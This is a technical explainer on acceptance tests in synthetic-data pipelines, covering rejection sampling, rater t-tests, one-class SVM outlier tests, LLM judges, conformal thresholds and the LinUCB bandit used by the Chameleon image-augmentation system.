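# Acceptance tests as reward signals for generating synthetic data

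## What an acceptance test does to generated data

Synthetic data is generated by a model rather than recorded from the world. Developers use it when real data is scarce, expensive, private or unbalanced. It can give a language model more examples of a rare skill, or add pictures of people who are mostly missing from an image collection. Generative models also produce many broken or useless samples, so pipelines usually check each one before keeping it. An acceptance test is any rule that passes or fails a single generated sample. The test may use a program that tries to parse the sample, a second model that judges it, a statistical check on its features, or a panel of human raters. Papers on language models usually call it a verifier.

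A pipeline can use the result of an acceptance test as a filter, to decide which samples enter the dataset, or as a reward, to train the generator (the model that produces the candidate samples). A reward is a number that a learning algorithm tries to maximize on average, and here it is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Filtering leaves the generator unchanged, while training on the reward changes what it produces next. Both can raise the share of usable samples, but both can also shift the mix of samples in ways the test doesn't measure, which causes much of the trouble with acceptance tests.

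### Generate, test, keep or discard

The basic loop is to draw an input, generate an output from it, test the output, keep or discard it, and repeat until there is enough data. This loop now runs at very large scale. Generated text makes up about 13% of the training mix of the language model Laguna XS.2, from a pool of some 4.4 trillion generated tokens, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

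*Chameleon* (Erfanian, Jagadish and Asudeh, 2024) describes a system for adding images of under-represented groups to existing datasets. The system sends a text prompt to the image generator DALL·E 2, usually with a real photograph from the dataset as a guide. Each new image must pass a quality test, which checks whether it looks realistic to people, and an outlier test, which checks whether it lies in the region where most of the real images lie. If it fails either test, the system discards it and tries again. In one run on a dataset of face portraits, 231 of the 307 generated images passed both tests, an acceptance rate of 75%. The run cost $4.91, or about 1.6 cents per image generated and 2.1 cents per image kept.

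Acceptance rates elsewhere are often much lower. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's open-source framework for such pipelines. One of its workflows generated 300,000 database queries and kept 96,500. Another started from 50,000 seeds and ended with about 7,000 usable records of an AI agent searching the web. Some pipelines try to repair a failed sample before discarding it. *VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an image pipeline in which a judge model gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether an image matches a one-sentence statement. After a no, the system can request a small edit to the image, and it discards the sample only when the retries run out.

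A filter can only select from what the generator already makes. In *DesignOrbit* (2026), for example, the system generates videos that circle a design, such as a building, and its verifier accepts only those with a steady radius, a consistent direction and a sweep of at least 351 degrees. The base generator, meaning the model before any optimisation against the test, produced roughly 300 videos, and none passed. The first usable clips came from about 2,160 synthetic composites, of which 13.9% passed. A model then trained on those clips produced videos that passed 9.6% of the time.

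When the pass/fail result serves as a reward, the learner may be a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a reward for that option only, and learns which gives the most reward. Chameleon uses one to choose the guide photograph, with a reward of 1 whenever the resulting image passes both tests. The alternative is to train a generator directly on the reward. The same test can both select data and supply a training reward. In the work of Greco and colleagues, a program checks whether a response conforms exactly to a required data format. The pipeline uses that check to select responses for a dataset, and the language model Nemotron 3 Nano was rewarded in training for exact conformance on about 9,000 tasks of this type. Because the reward is always 1 or 0, its average equals the acceptance rate, so an algorithm that maximises only this reward is maximising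 only the acceptance rate.

### Exact rejection sampling

Developers often call the loop "rejection sampling". Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the name to computational statistics, where it means sampling from a difficult distribution by drawing from an easier one and discarding some of the draws. In language-model work, a reward model usually scores answers for quality, and developers train on the best ones. This practice is looser and lacks the statistical method's guarantee.

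Call the source distribution p. This is the distribution from which the original, real dataset came. Call the generator's distribution q, and find a number M large enough that p(x) is never more than M times q(x), for any sample x. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Draw a sample x from the generator.
2. Compute p(x)/(M q(x)), which always lies between 0 and 1.
3. Keep x with that probability, and otherwise discard it.

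The chance that the generator produces x and the procedure keeps it is q(x) × p(x)/(M q(x)), which equals p(x)/M because q(x) cancels. Adding up p(x)/M over all possible samples gives the acceptance rate, 1/M, and dividing p(x)/M by that rate gives p(x). So the accepted samples follow the source distribution exactly, however skewed the generator was, as long as it sometimes produces everything that the source contains. Otherwise, no finite M exists and the method fails.

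This is hard to do with large generative models because nobody can write down p, and often not q either. In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) estimated p/q for generative adversarial networks using the discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real samples from generated ones. A perfect discriminator would output D = p/(p + q), the probability that a sample is real, so D/(1 − D) would equal p/q. They used the largest ratio among 10,000 generated samples as an estimate of M and updated it whenever they found a larger one.

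On a toy problem with 25 clusters of points, the method raised the share of high-quality samples from 70% to 90%, and the samples still covered an average of 24.8 clusters after rejection. On realistic data, 98.9% of a batch of 20,000 generated samples had less than a one-in-10,000 chance of acceptance, so Azadi and colleagues added an adjustable constant that lets more samples through but makes the sampling inexact.

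Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* that M tends to be enormous for high-dimensional data such as images, so the low rate is not specific to this setup. Suppose a sample has 100 independent features, and the ratio of source to generator has a maximum of 1.1 for each one. M for the whole sample is then 1.1 to the power of 100, or nearly 14,000. The pipeline would keep only about one sample in 14,000, even though the generator is never far off on any single feature.

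### A quality filter on the same generator

Suppose a generator of street photographs produces day, dusk and night scenes. In real photographs, their shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The generator makes slightly too many day scenes and half as many night scenes as it should. A quality test passes 90% of the day scenes, 60% of the dusk scenes and 30% of the night scenes, perhaps because dark images are harder to render well or because the judge's confidence is lower for them.

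| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the source, p | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share from the generator, q | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ratio p/q | 0.83 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Exact rejection: chance of keeping (M = 2) | 0.417 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Exact rejection: share of the result | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Quality test: pass rate | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Quality test: share of the result | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

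Out of 1,000 generated images, exact rejection keeps 250 day scenes, 150 dusk scenes and all 100 night scenes, which restores the proportions of the real photographs. The quality test keeps 540, 180 and 30. It accepts 750 images instead of 500, but only one in 25 of them is a night scene, compared with one in five of the real photographs.

KL divergence measures this damage. For two distributions a and b, KL(a, b) is the sum of a × ln(a/b) over all kinds. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Before filtering, KL(source, generator) is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.05. After filtering, KL(source, result) is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.72) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.24) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.04), or about 0.21. The filter makes the divergence about four times as large, and most of the increase comes from the night scenes.

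KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the result first and the source second, it is 0.14. If the test fails every night scene, KL(source, result) is infinite, while KL(result, source) is only about 0.26. When the source is the target, KL(source, result) is the forward KL, which heavily penalises a model for missing part of the target. KL(result, source) is the reverse KL, which penalises a model for generating data outside the target but penalises gaps fairly lightly.

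The quality test is still useful because it removes images that look wrong within each kind, a benefit not included in the calculation over three shares. It can even move the mix closer to the source if the kinds that the generator overproduces fail more often, but the test does not ensure this. Verine and colleagues give the general rule that if a(x) is the chance of accepting x, the accepted samples follow q(x)a(x), rescaled so that the total is 1. To recover the source, the chance of acceptance has to be proportional to p(x)/q(x), which is a different quantity from how realistic an image looks.

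Even a good estimate of the ratio does not help if a pipeline uses it as a plain cut-off. Azadi and colleagues rejected that shortcut because a sample that the generator overproduces should still appear some of the time. In the street example, keeping only the kinds with a ratio of at least 1 would delete every day scene, and day scenes make up half of the real data.

The problem is which images the quality test discards, not how many. Verine and colleagues worked out the best acceptance rule for a pipeline that can discard only a limited share of its samples. The rule scales up the exact probabilities, capping each at 1, until the share discarded falls to that limit. At the quality test's acceptance rate of 75%, this rule would keep 68% of the day scenes, 81% of the dusk scenes and all of the night scenes, and KL(source, result) would fall to about 0.02. The quality test discards the same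 share of images but moves the mix in the opposite direction.

Greco and colleagues warn that generate-and-discard filtering can skew the mix of accepted samples. They advise setting properties such as topic and difficulty before generation, checking the mix again after filtering, and correcting any skew by changing the inputs. Zhou and colleagues used quotas to build a dataset with exactly 1,000 accepted samples for each of ten tasks, so filtering cannot reduce a hard task's share, although it can still change the mix within a task.

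Without such a quota, the selection rule can empty a category. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Taking the best answer per prompt keeps one for every prompt, while taking the five best answers overall keeps two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. Filters on real text have a similar side effect. Laguna's developers first selected web pages with a strict, high-precision pipeline, which left too much repetition in the most valued subsets. For the later model, they rejected only pages confidently identified as noise and ranked the rest, keeping some middling material for variety.

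### Two meanings of "the original distribution"

So far, the distribution to preserve has been the source distribution, which Erfanian and colleagues call the "original distribution." They say their tests are inspired by rejection sampling but are not an instance of it, and do not guarantee that the distribution is preserved. Each test evaluates one image at a time, so every image in a set can pass even if the set is unrepresentative. Their portrait dataset held 661 images, of which 55 showed Black people, 40 Hispanic people and 33 Middle Eastern people. The system was meant to change those shares, so a perfect match was not the aim, but they wanted to keep other features, such as the setting and style of the photographs.

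In research on training language models, the same words tend to mean something else. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) start from a language model, the base generator, and a verifier that marks each answer correct or incorrect. Their ideal is the filtered distribution, which is the base generator's distribution restricted to answers that pass, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Among distributions that produce only passing answers, it is the closest to the base generator in KL divergence. The "original" whose diversity they want to conserve is therefore the base generator, not a real dataset.

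The street photographs show how much the two goals can differ. Counting only the shares of the three kinds, the quality filter's output has a KL divergence from the generator of about 0.04, slightly lower than the figure of about 0.05 for exact rejection. Measured against the source, the filter's divergence is 0.21 and exact rejection's is zero.

The right reference depends on the task. Kruszewski and colleagues test their method on formal mathematical proofs, where a hard theorem may be provable only by a rare approach, so it is valuable to keep every correct proof the base generator can already find. For a portrait collection, the base generator's habits may be part of what needs correcting. Results about "preserving the distribution" can refer to either the base generator or the real data, and a guarantee for the base generator does not extend to the real data unless the two already match.

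## The quality test and the outlier test, step by step

Chameleon's quality test and outlier test both use the real dataset as their reference. Each converts a graded measurement into a pass or fail at some threshold, so the result depends as much on the threshold as on the measurement.

### Raters and a t-test

People disagree about whether even real photographs look realistic, so Erfanian and colleagues based the quality test on a comparison with real images. They first measured how often a randomly chosen rater labels a real image as realistic. On UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 face photographs, the estimate from ten raters was 0.86, so they labelled about one real face in seven as unrealistic. A second group of 27 raters then each looked at 200 generated images, 25 to a page, and marked the ones that looked unrealistic. There were 831 generated images, so each received about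 6.5 ratings on average.

For each generated image, the system takes the share of raters who found it realistic, m, and runs a one-sided t-test. This is a standard way to check whether the average of a small sample falls below a given value by more than chance would explain. The formula is

t = (m − 0.86) / (s/√N)

where N is the number of ratings and s is their standard deviation. A table of the t-distribution converts t into a p-value, the probability of ratings at least this low if the image were as convincing as a real one. The system discards the image if the p-value is below a chosen significance level, α, and otherwise keeps it.

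In Chameleon, a larger α is stricter, unlike in most scientific work, where a smaller α is stricter because researchers need stronger evidence before they can claim an effect. Chameleon's starting assumption is that the image is as good as a real one, and the system needs evidence to discard it. Raising α reduces the evidence needed, so α = 0.4 is stricter than α = 0.1.

Suppose five people rate an image and two find it realistic. Then m is 0.4, s is 0.548, and s/√5 is 0.245, so t is −0.46/0.245, or about −1.88. With five ratings, that corresponds to a p-value of 0.067, and the image fails at both levels. The other cases work the same way:

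| Raters who find the image realistic | t | p-value | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | −1.88 | 0.067 | Fail | Fail |
| 3 of 5 | −1.06 | 0.174 | Pass | Fail |
| 4 of 5 | −0.30 | 0.390 | Pass | Fail |
| 5 of 5 | undefined | undefined | Pass | Pass |

When all five agree, s is zero and the formula cannot be applied, but the average is above 0.86, so there is no reason to discard the image. With five raters, α = 0.1 therefore amounts to a majority vote and α = 0.4 to unanimity, roughly as Erfanian and colleagues describe the two settings.

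An image with four favourable votes out of five fails only narrowly. If the ten raters had put the rate for real images at 0.85 instead of 0.86, the p-value would be 0.41 and the image would pass. The t-test is also only an approximation for yes-or-no votes, and an exact binomial calculation gives a p-value of 0.53, well above α = 0.4. With six raters, five favourable votes are enough to pass at the same α, so an image with one unfavourable vote can fail with five raters but pass with six.

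Having few raters lets weak samples pass at the lenient setting, because the test rejects an image only on strong evidence, which five votes rarely provide. If only 60% of people would find an image realistic, five random raters would still give it at least three favourable votes 68% of the time, so it would usually pass at α = 0.1. An image that only 40% of people would find realistic would pass 32% of the time. More raters would fix much of this. Six favourable votes out of ten is the same share as three out of five, but the p-value drops to about 0.07 and the image fails.

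The strict setting, which requires five favourable votes out of five, rejects most weak images. An image that 60% of people find realistic would pass only 8% of the time. But an image as convincing as the average real one, which 86% of people find realistic, would pass only 47% of the time, so the system would discard about half of the images it should keep.

A pass therefore means only that the raters' votes did not give enough evidence to discard the image. A pipeline could instead require evidence that the image is good, but it would need more raters. With five raters, an image that 70% of people find realistic gets a unanimous favourable vote 17% of the time. Bringing that chance below 10% requires seven raters who all agree.

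### The one-class support vector machine

An image can look realistic and still not belong in the dataset, like a close-up portrait among wide shots of offices. The outlier test is meant to catch such images. For this test, Chameleon converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces so that similar images get similar lists. In the UTKFace experiments, the network was MobileNetV3, a compact image-recognition model.

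The system then fits a one-class support vector machine to the embeddings of the real images. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it learns a boundary from a single class, so nobody has to collect examples of outliers. In *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) set out to find a simple region such that a new sample from the same source would fall outside it with a probability chosen in advance, called ν (the Greek letter nu).

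Suppose there are n real images, and the embedding of image i is vᵢ. A function φ maps each embedding into another space, usually one with more dimensions, where a flat boundary can do the work of a curved one. The method finds the vector w and the offset ρ that

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ,

subject to w·φ(vᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every real image.

The product w·φ(v) is an image's score, and real images should score at least ρ. Some score lower, and ξᵢ is the amount by which image i falls short. The last term, −ρ, pushes the threshold ρ up, which draws the boundary more tightly around the data. The first term stops the method from raising ρ merely by making w larger. The middle term adds a penalty for every real image that scores below ρ, and the penalty is larger when ν is small. The system accepts a new image with embedding v if w·φ(v) − ρ is zero or more.

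*Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort, 2015) gives an equivalent form of the problem that makes the role of ν easier to see. In this form, the score of a new image is a weighted sum of its similarities to the real images. The weights add up to 1, no weight can exceed 1/(νn), and every real image outside the boundary has the maximum weight. With 100 real images and ν = 0.3, the maximum weight is 1/30, so at most 30 real images can lie outside, because a 31st would push the total above 1. As the number of real images grows, the share outside approaches ν under mild conditions.

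The measure of similarity, called the kernel, affects the shape of the accepted region. With a linear kernel, the region is everything on one side of a flat surface in the embedding space. It extends without limit, so an image can be far from every real image and still pass. With a Gaussian kernel, also called a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, similarity fades with distance, and the accepted region stays near the data. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly similarity fades. If the bandwidth is too small, the region shrinks to patches around the training images. If it is too large, the region spreads over gaps where there are no real images.

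These choices affect the results. With ν = 0.3, Erfanian and colleagues found that images generated without a guide photograph passed 53% of the time with the linear kernel and 44% with the RBF kernel. They also assume that the embeddings are accurate, which they list as a limitation. If two images differ only in a detail that the network does not capture, such as a slightly misshapen ear, their embeddings will be almost identical and no boundary can separate them.

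### Why a perfect generator should sometimes fail

With ν = 0.3, up to about 30% of the real training images lie outside the boundary. These may be good images with unusual poses, lighting or faces, which the method excludes because of how ν is set. A generator that reproduced the source distribution exactly would also make such images, and the test would reject about the same share of its images as of real ones. The right pass rate is therefore the rate for real images, here about 70%.

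If real images pass 70% of the time and generated images always pass, the generator is more concentrated than the source, because it never produces anything from a region that holds 30% of the real data. KL divergence measures this mismatch. KL(generator, source) is at least ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36, however good the images look, and KL(source, generator) is infinite. If generated images pass 90% of the time, KL(generator, source) is still at least 0.12. A pass rate well below 70% also indicates a mismatch, but in that case the generator produces too many images outside the usual region.

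If the generator is already perfect, the ratio of source to generator is 1 everywhere, so exact rejection sampling keeps every sample. But the outlier test discards about 30% of them, cutting off the unusual part of the distribution. Erfanian and colleagues called it the "data distribution test" in their February 2024 preprint. The published version's name, "outlier test", is more accurate.

The pass rate for training images is an imperfect target, however, because the boundary was fitted to those same images. Thomas and colleagues showed that this problem can be serious by drawing 1,000 points from two round clusters and trying to recover the smallest region containing 95% of the distribution. With ν set to 0.05, the obvious choice, no bandwidth recovered the region well, and even the best one overfitted the sample.

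Their remedy was to fit the model on 80% of the data, with ν at 0.4, and then move the threshold until 95% of the remaining points passed. They repeated this over several random splits and averaged the results. The averaged version beat the best standard result over a wide range of bandwidths. Their automatic method for choosing the bandwidth only works in up to about ten dimensions, and image embeddings have far more. But anyone can set the threshold on held-out data, or measure the share of held-out real images that pass and use it as the target for generated ones.

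By this standard, some of Chameleon's images came close. When the system used randomly chosen real photographs as guides, its images passed at average rates of 71% with the linear kernel and 69% with the RBF kernel. These rates are encouraging, but they don't prove that the generated set matches the real one, because a generator could also reach 70% by producing the same typical portrait seven times out of ten and noise the rest of the time. Only a set-level test, which compares whole collections, could detect that.

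The 30% limit also applies only to the real images as a whole, not to each group. In Chameleon's portrait dataset, the Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern portraits together make up 19% of the images. With ν = 0.3, all of them could lie outside the boundary without exceeding the limit. That is an extreme case, but the groups Chameleon is meant to add are rare in the data it uses to learn the boundary. Measuring the pass rate of real images for each group would show whether the test rejects these groups more often than others.

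The same reasoning applies to the quality test. If each image gets five ratings and real images have a rate of 0.86, about 98% of them would pass at α = 0.1 and 47% at α = 0.4. If the two tests fail images independently, real images would pass both about 68% of the time at α = 0.1 and 33% at α = 0.4. A bandit or training algorithm that maximises the acceptance rate would keep raising it above these figures where possible.

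### Automated judges

Human raters are the most expensive part of Chameleon's tests. Rating 831 images took 5,400 individual judgements. In their preprint, Erfanian and colleagues looked for a cheaper substitute among three existing image-quality tools, NIQE, BRISQUE and NIMA. They collected human ratings for 271 generated faces, and the quality test at α = 0.1 rejected 27 of them. They adjusted each tool's threshold so that it also rejected 27, and measured its overlap with the quality test using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of images rejected by both divided by the number rejected by either.

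The scores were 0.127 for NIQE and 0.068 for the other two. NIQE matched the raters on about six of the 27 images, and BRISQUE and NIMA on three or four. Choosing 27 images at random would match 2.7 on average, so BRISQUE and NIMA did barely better than chance. One likely reason is that the tools measure a different kind of quality. NIQE compares the local brightness and contrast of an image with those of a training set, so it could give a good score to a sharp, well-lit face with its eyes in the wrong place.

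Many pipelines now use a language model or a reward model as the judge. Such a judge can assess content as well as surface quality, but the result depends heavily on its criteria and the information it is given. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of judge on FaithDial, a benchmark of dialogue responses labelled for faithfulness to a source text. They used 3,507 examples and three Qwen3 judge models with 14, 27 and 35 billion parameters.

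One judge checked the claims in the response against the exact source passage. Another saw a passage retrieved afterwards, and a third scored general quality without seeing any source. With the largest model, their F1 scores (which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) were 0.61, 0.59 and 0.18. With the smallest model, retrieved passages led to slightly higher F1 scores than exact ones.

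The judge without the source accepted only 14% to 45% of the faithful responses, depending on the model. Larger models did worse because they applied the same quality criteria more strictly. A stronger judge does not help if the criteria have little to do with faithfulness.

When the judges had the exact source, they also did better answering a checklist of specific questions (F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.69) than giving one overall score (0.45 to 0.54).

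### Choosing a threshold with conformal prediction

A judge's score still needs a cut-off, and developers often pick a round number such as 0.5. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a cut-off with a known error rate, using a small set of carefully checked examples. *Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to synthetic data. A reliable but expensive judge scores a small calibration set, a cheaper judge scores everything, and the method finds how high the cheaper judge's score must be for the pipeline to accept an example.

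One experiment started from 853 short descriptions of medical symptoms, each with a diagnosis. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, wrote five more sentences for each description, 4,265 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheap judge, scored all of them. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the expensive judge, also scored 500 of them, the five written for each of 100 descriptions. A sentence counted as bad if the expensive judge scored it below 0.5.

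Suppose the five sentences for one description score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge fails the ones that scored 0.7 and 0.4. To keep out both bad sentences, the cut-off has to be just above 0.7, which also rejects the good sentence that scored 0.6. Doing this for all 100 descriptions gives 100 cut-offs. In the simplest version of the method, the 91st smallest becomes the cut-off for every new description. If a new description comes from the same source as the others, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. So the chance that the chosen cut-off keeps out all of its bad sentences is at least 91/101, or just over 90%.

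This simple version can be too strict for easy cases and too lenient for hard ones. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer adapting the cut-off to each item, based on how similar items behaved in the calibration set, although the guarantee is then approximate.

The adaptive cut-off gave the best results in most comparisons. On a credit-card dataset in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, a classifier trained without synthetic data had an F1 score of 0.73. Adding synthetic data lowered the score to 0.71, whether the data was unfiltered or filtered with a fixed cut-off, but filtering with the adaptive cut-off raised it to 0.81. On the three text tasks, the gain over using no synthetic data was at most about 3 percentage points.

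They also tested a small image task, distinguishing arctic foxes from toucans. DALL·E 2 generated the synthetic images by filling in masked parts of real photographs, and they deliberately mixed in bad images. Accuracy was 78.6% without synthetic data, 82.3% with the adaptive cut-off and 76.3% with a single conformal cut-off. These are averages of five runs that varied by several points, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, a statistical guarantee on the filter does not ensure a better classifier.

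The guarantee has limits. It assumes the expensive judge is correct, so it doesn't account for mistakes that both judges share. It also assumes that new samples come from the same distribution as the calibration set, which stops being true once a pipeline trains the generator on the test results. And it covers only bad samples that get through, so a filter that rejects everything would satisfy it. Wu and colleagues found that the accepted data became somewhat less varied as they raised the required quality.

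Thomas and colleagues use held-out real data to set a threshold that fixes the share of good samples that pass, whereas the conformal cut-off limits the bad samples that pass. A pipeline that needs to control both has to measure both, on real samples and on generated ones.

### Combining tests and repairing failures

Each of Chameleon's two tests covers something the other can miss. The value of a second test depends on how many bad samples it catches that the first would have let through. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this for text. They had three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, write questions and answers based on 1,500 passages from commercial contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. Each model produced about 8,000 samples. The researchers planted known failures, such as answers that contradict the source, in about 20% of the samples.

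Every sample then went through two tests, which they call gates. The hallucination gate compared the answer's claims with the original passage and required a score of 0.8. The reward gate scored the general quality of the question and answer, without the passage, and required 0.7. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, the results were as follows:

| Generator | Rejected by hallucination gate only | Rejected by reward gate only | Rejected by both | Accepted |
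|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 7.3% | 32.3% | 18.4% | 42.1% |
| 4 billion | 6.5% | 38.6% | 21.6% | 33.3% |
| 8 billion | 8.5% | 36.6% | 17.8% | 37.1% |

The samples rejected by the two tests had a Jaccard similarity of 0.28 to 0.32 here, and 0.23 to 0.31 with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the tests reject largely different samples and that a pipeline needs both.

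The figures support this better in one direction than in the other. About two thirds of the samples that the reward gate rejected had passed the hallucination gate, so the reward gate adds a great deal. But with the larger judge, the reward gate also rejected 68% to 77% of the samples that the hallucination gate rejected. The overlap looks small mainly because the reward gate rejects about twice as many samples. For the 8-billion-parameter generator, both gates rejected 18% of samples, compared with the 14% expected if the gates were unrelated. The hallucination gate rejected 6.5% to 8.5% of the corpus that the reward gate had passed. These rejections may still be worth having, because the answers score well on general quality but make claims that the source does not support.

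Even together, the gates missed many of the planted failures. For the two larger generators, they caught 82% to 90% of the answers that contradicted the source or belonged to the wrong domain, but only 28% to 42% of the failures in which the instruction was poor. For the smallest generator, they missed most failures of every type.

Each added test rejects more samples, and most pipelines discard them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to repair them instead. When an answer failed the hallucination gate, the system used its score to guess the cause. A very low score suggested that the prompt had not tied the answer closely enough to the passage, so the system first tried a stricter prompt. A higher score suggested bad luck in sampling, so the system first tried regenerating the answer at different settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. When an answer failed the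 reward gate, the system rewrote it once to improve the aspect with the lowest score.

The comparison was with naive retry, which generates up to five fresh answers from the original prompt. The percentages below are for the 14-billion-parameter judge:

| Generator | Accepted after repair | Accepted after naive retry | Rejects recovered by repair | Rejects recovered by naive retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
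| 1.7 billion | 71.6% | 68.4% | 32.5% | 24.9% |
| 4 billion | 85.8% | 73.6% | 66.3% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion | 88.5% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 34.6% |

With repair, the three generators produced 19,940 accepted samples, 42% more than the 14,047 that passed on the first attempt. About half of the answers that the system repaired for the hallucination gate then failed the reward gate.

It is less clear whether the extra samples are good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that, for the largest generator, repair caught 89.3% of the planted failures and naive retry caught only 48.7%. If "caught" means finally rejected, the 89.3% figure does not fit the table, because planted failures made up about 20% of the samples. Rejecting 89.3% of them would remove about 18% of all samples, but the pipeline rejected only 11.5%. The lower figure for naive retry is not necessarily bad, because a fresh answer may not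 contain the planted mistake.

Any kind of retry also makes it more likely that the tests will accept a bad answer. If a generator keeps producing bad answers to some prompt and each has a 20% chance of passing, at least one of six attempts will pass 74% of the time.

As a final check, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version of the data and measured how closely its answers matched reference answers, using a word-overlap score called ROUGE-L. Applying both gates raised the score from 0.523 to 0.539 for the smallest generator and from 0.573 to 0.576 for the largest. With repaired samples, the largest generator's score was 0.559. Switching from the smallest generator to the largest without filtering raised the score by 0.05, about three times the largest gain from filtering. The researchers caution that many of the differences between filters could be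 noise, and every model in the study came from the same family.

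## Using acceptance as the reward of a bandit

Chameleon's user pays for each generated image, even one that fails and is discarded. A well-chosen guide photograph makes failure less likely, so Erfanian and colleagues use a bandit to learn which guides tend to lead to accepted images.

### Which images the dataset lacks

Before generating anything, Chameleon finds the groups that are too small. The user names the attributes, such as gender, race and age group, and sets a minimum number of images per group. A dataset might hold 200 women and 150 Black people but only 40 Black women. If the minimum is 50, the group of Black women is too small, although both wider groups are large enough. Chameleon fills the most general of the undersized groups first.

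If a dataset has too few Black people and too few people over 60, one new image of a Black woman over 60 counts towards both groups. Finding the smallest set of images that fills every gap is NP-hard, so Chameleon uses a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the combination of attributes belonging to the most unfilled groups. Erfanian and colleagues tested this rule on UTKFace with four minimum group sizes, and each time it needed fewer images than picking combinations at random or starting with the smallest gap.

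This step sets a target number for each combination, and the system retries until it has enough accepted images, so the bandit has no effect on how many images of Black women enter the dataset. It can still change what those images look like, because each guide passes on its background and framing.

### Guides and masks

DALL·E 2 accepts a guide photograph and a mask that marks the part to regenerate. Chameleon masks the person, prompts DALL·E 2 to generate a new person from the target group, and keeps the rest of the photograph. Erfanian and colleagues tried three masks. The "accurate" mask follows the person's outline, the "moderate" mask extends that outline by 10% of the image width, and the "imprecise" mask is a rectangle around the person.

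A tight mask keeps more of the real photograph, which helps the image pass the outlier test, but the new person has to fit the old outline. If the guide shows a toddler and the prompt asks for an elderly man, the result can easily look wrong.

The simplest way to choose a guide is to pick any real photograph at random. The "similar-tuple" strategy instead picks a photograph from a group that differs from the target group in one attribute. If that attribute is age, the guide must come from a neighbouring age group. The strategy doesn't use photographs of the target group itself, because there are so few that the new images would look too much alike. The bandit also changes one attribute, but it tries to learn which one to change.

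Erfanian and colleagues support random guides with a theorem, arguing that if the generator barely alters each guide, the KL divergence between the real and generated distributions stays below a small number ε. They acknowledge that this assumption is hard to verify, and the theorem doesn't cover the other strategies. The assumption also seems too weak for the conclusion, since it only requires the two probability densities to differ by less than ε at every point. A generator could meet that requirement and still never produce images from a region where the real density is positive but below ε, which would make KL(source, generated) infinite.

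### The LinUCB rule

The bandit has one arm for each attribute. If the target is an adult Asian woman, for example, choosing the "race" arm means using a photograph of an adult woman of another race as the guide, and choosing the "age group" arm means using a photograph of an Asian woman in another age group. The reward is 1 if the resulting image passes both tests and 0 otherwise.

The best arm may differ between target groups, so the bandit also receives a context, which is information available before it chooses an arm. Here the context is the target group, written as a one-hot vector f with one position for every possible combination of attributes. The vector has a 1 in the target's position and 0 everywhere else.

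Chameleon uses the LinUCB algorithm. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced it to choose news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page, with a reward of 1 for a click. On records of more than 33 million events, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored the context.

LinUCB assumes that the expected reward of each arm j is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context, with unknown weights θⱼ. For every arm it stores a matrix Aⱼ, which starts as the identity matrix I, and a vector bⱼ, which starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

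1. Estimate the weights of every arm as θⱼ = Aⱼ⁻¹bⱼ.
2. Give every arm the score f·θⱼ + a√(fᵀAⱼ⁻¹f).
3. Choose the arm with the highest score, generate an image and observe the reward r.
4. For the chosen arm only, add ffᵀ to Aⱼ and rf to bⱼ.

The estimate in step 1 is ridge regression, a least-squares fit that pulls the weights slightly towards zero. The square root in step 2 measures how uncertain the estimate is for this context, so arms with little evidence get a larger bonus. The exploration parameter a sets the size of the bonus. (Li and colleagues call it α, but here α is already the significance level of the quality test.) The bandit observes only the outcome of the arm it chooses, so without the bonus, one unlucky failure could permanently rule out a good arm.

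### A table of counts

With one-hot contexts, the matrix algebra becomes very simple. The product ffᵀ has a single 1, on the diagonal at the position of the target group. After n attempts with one arm for one group, that entry of Aⱼ is n + 1, and the matching entry of bⱼ is the number of passes. The score is then

score = passes/(n + 1) + a/√(n + 1).

Chameleon's bandit is a table with a row for each group and a column for each attribute, where every cell holds the numbers of attempts and passes. Dividing the passes by n + 1 instead of n, the number of attempts, gives the same estimate as starting every cell with one failed attempt.

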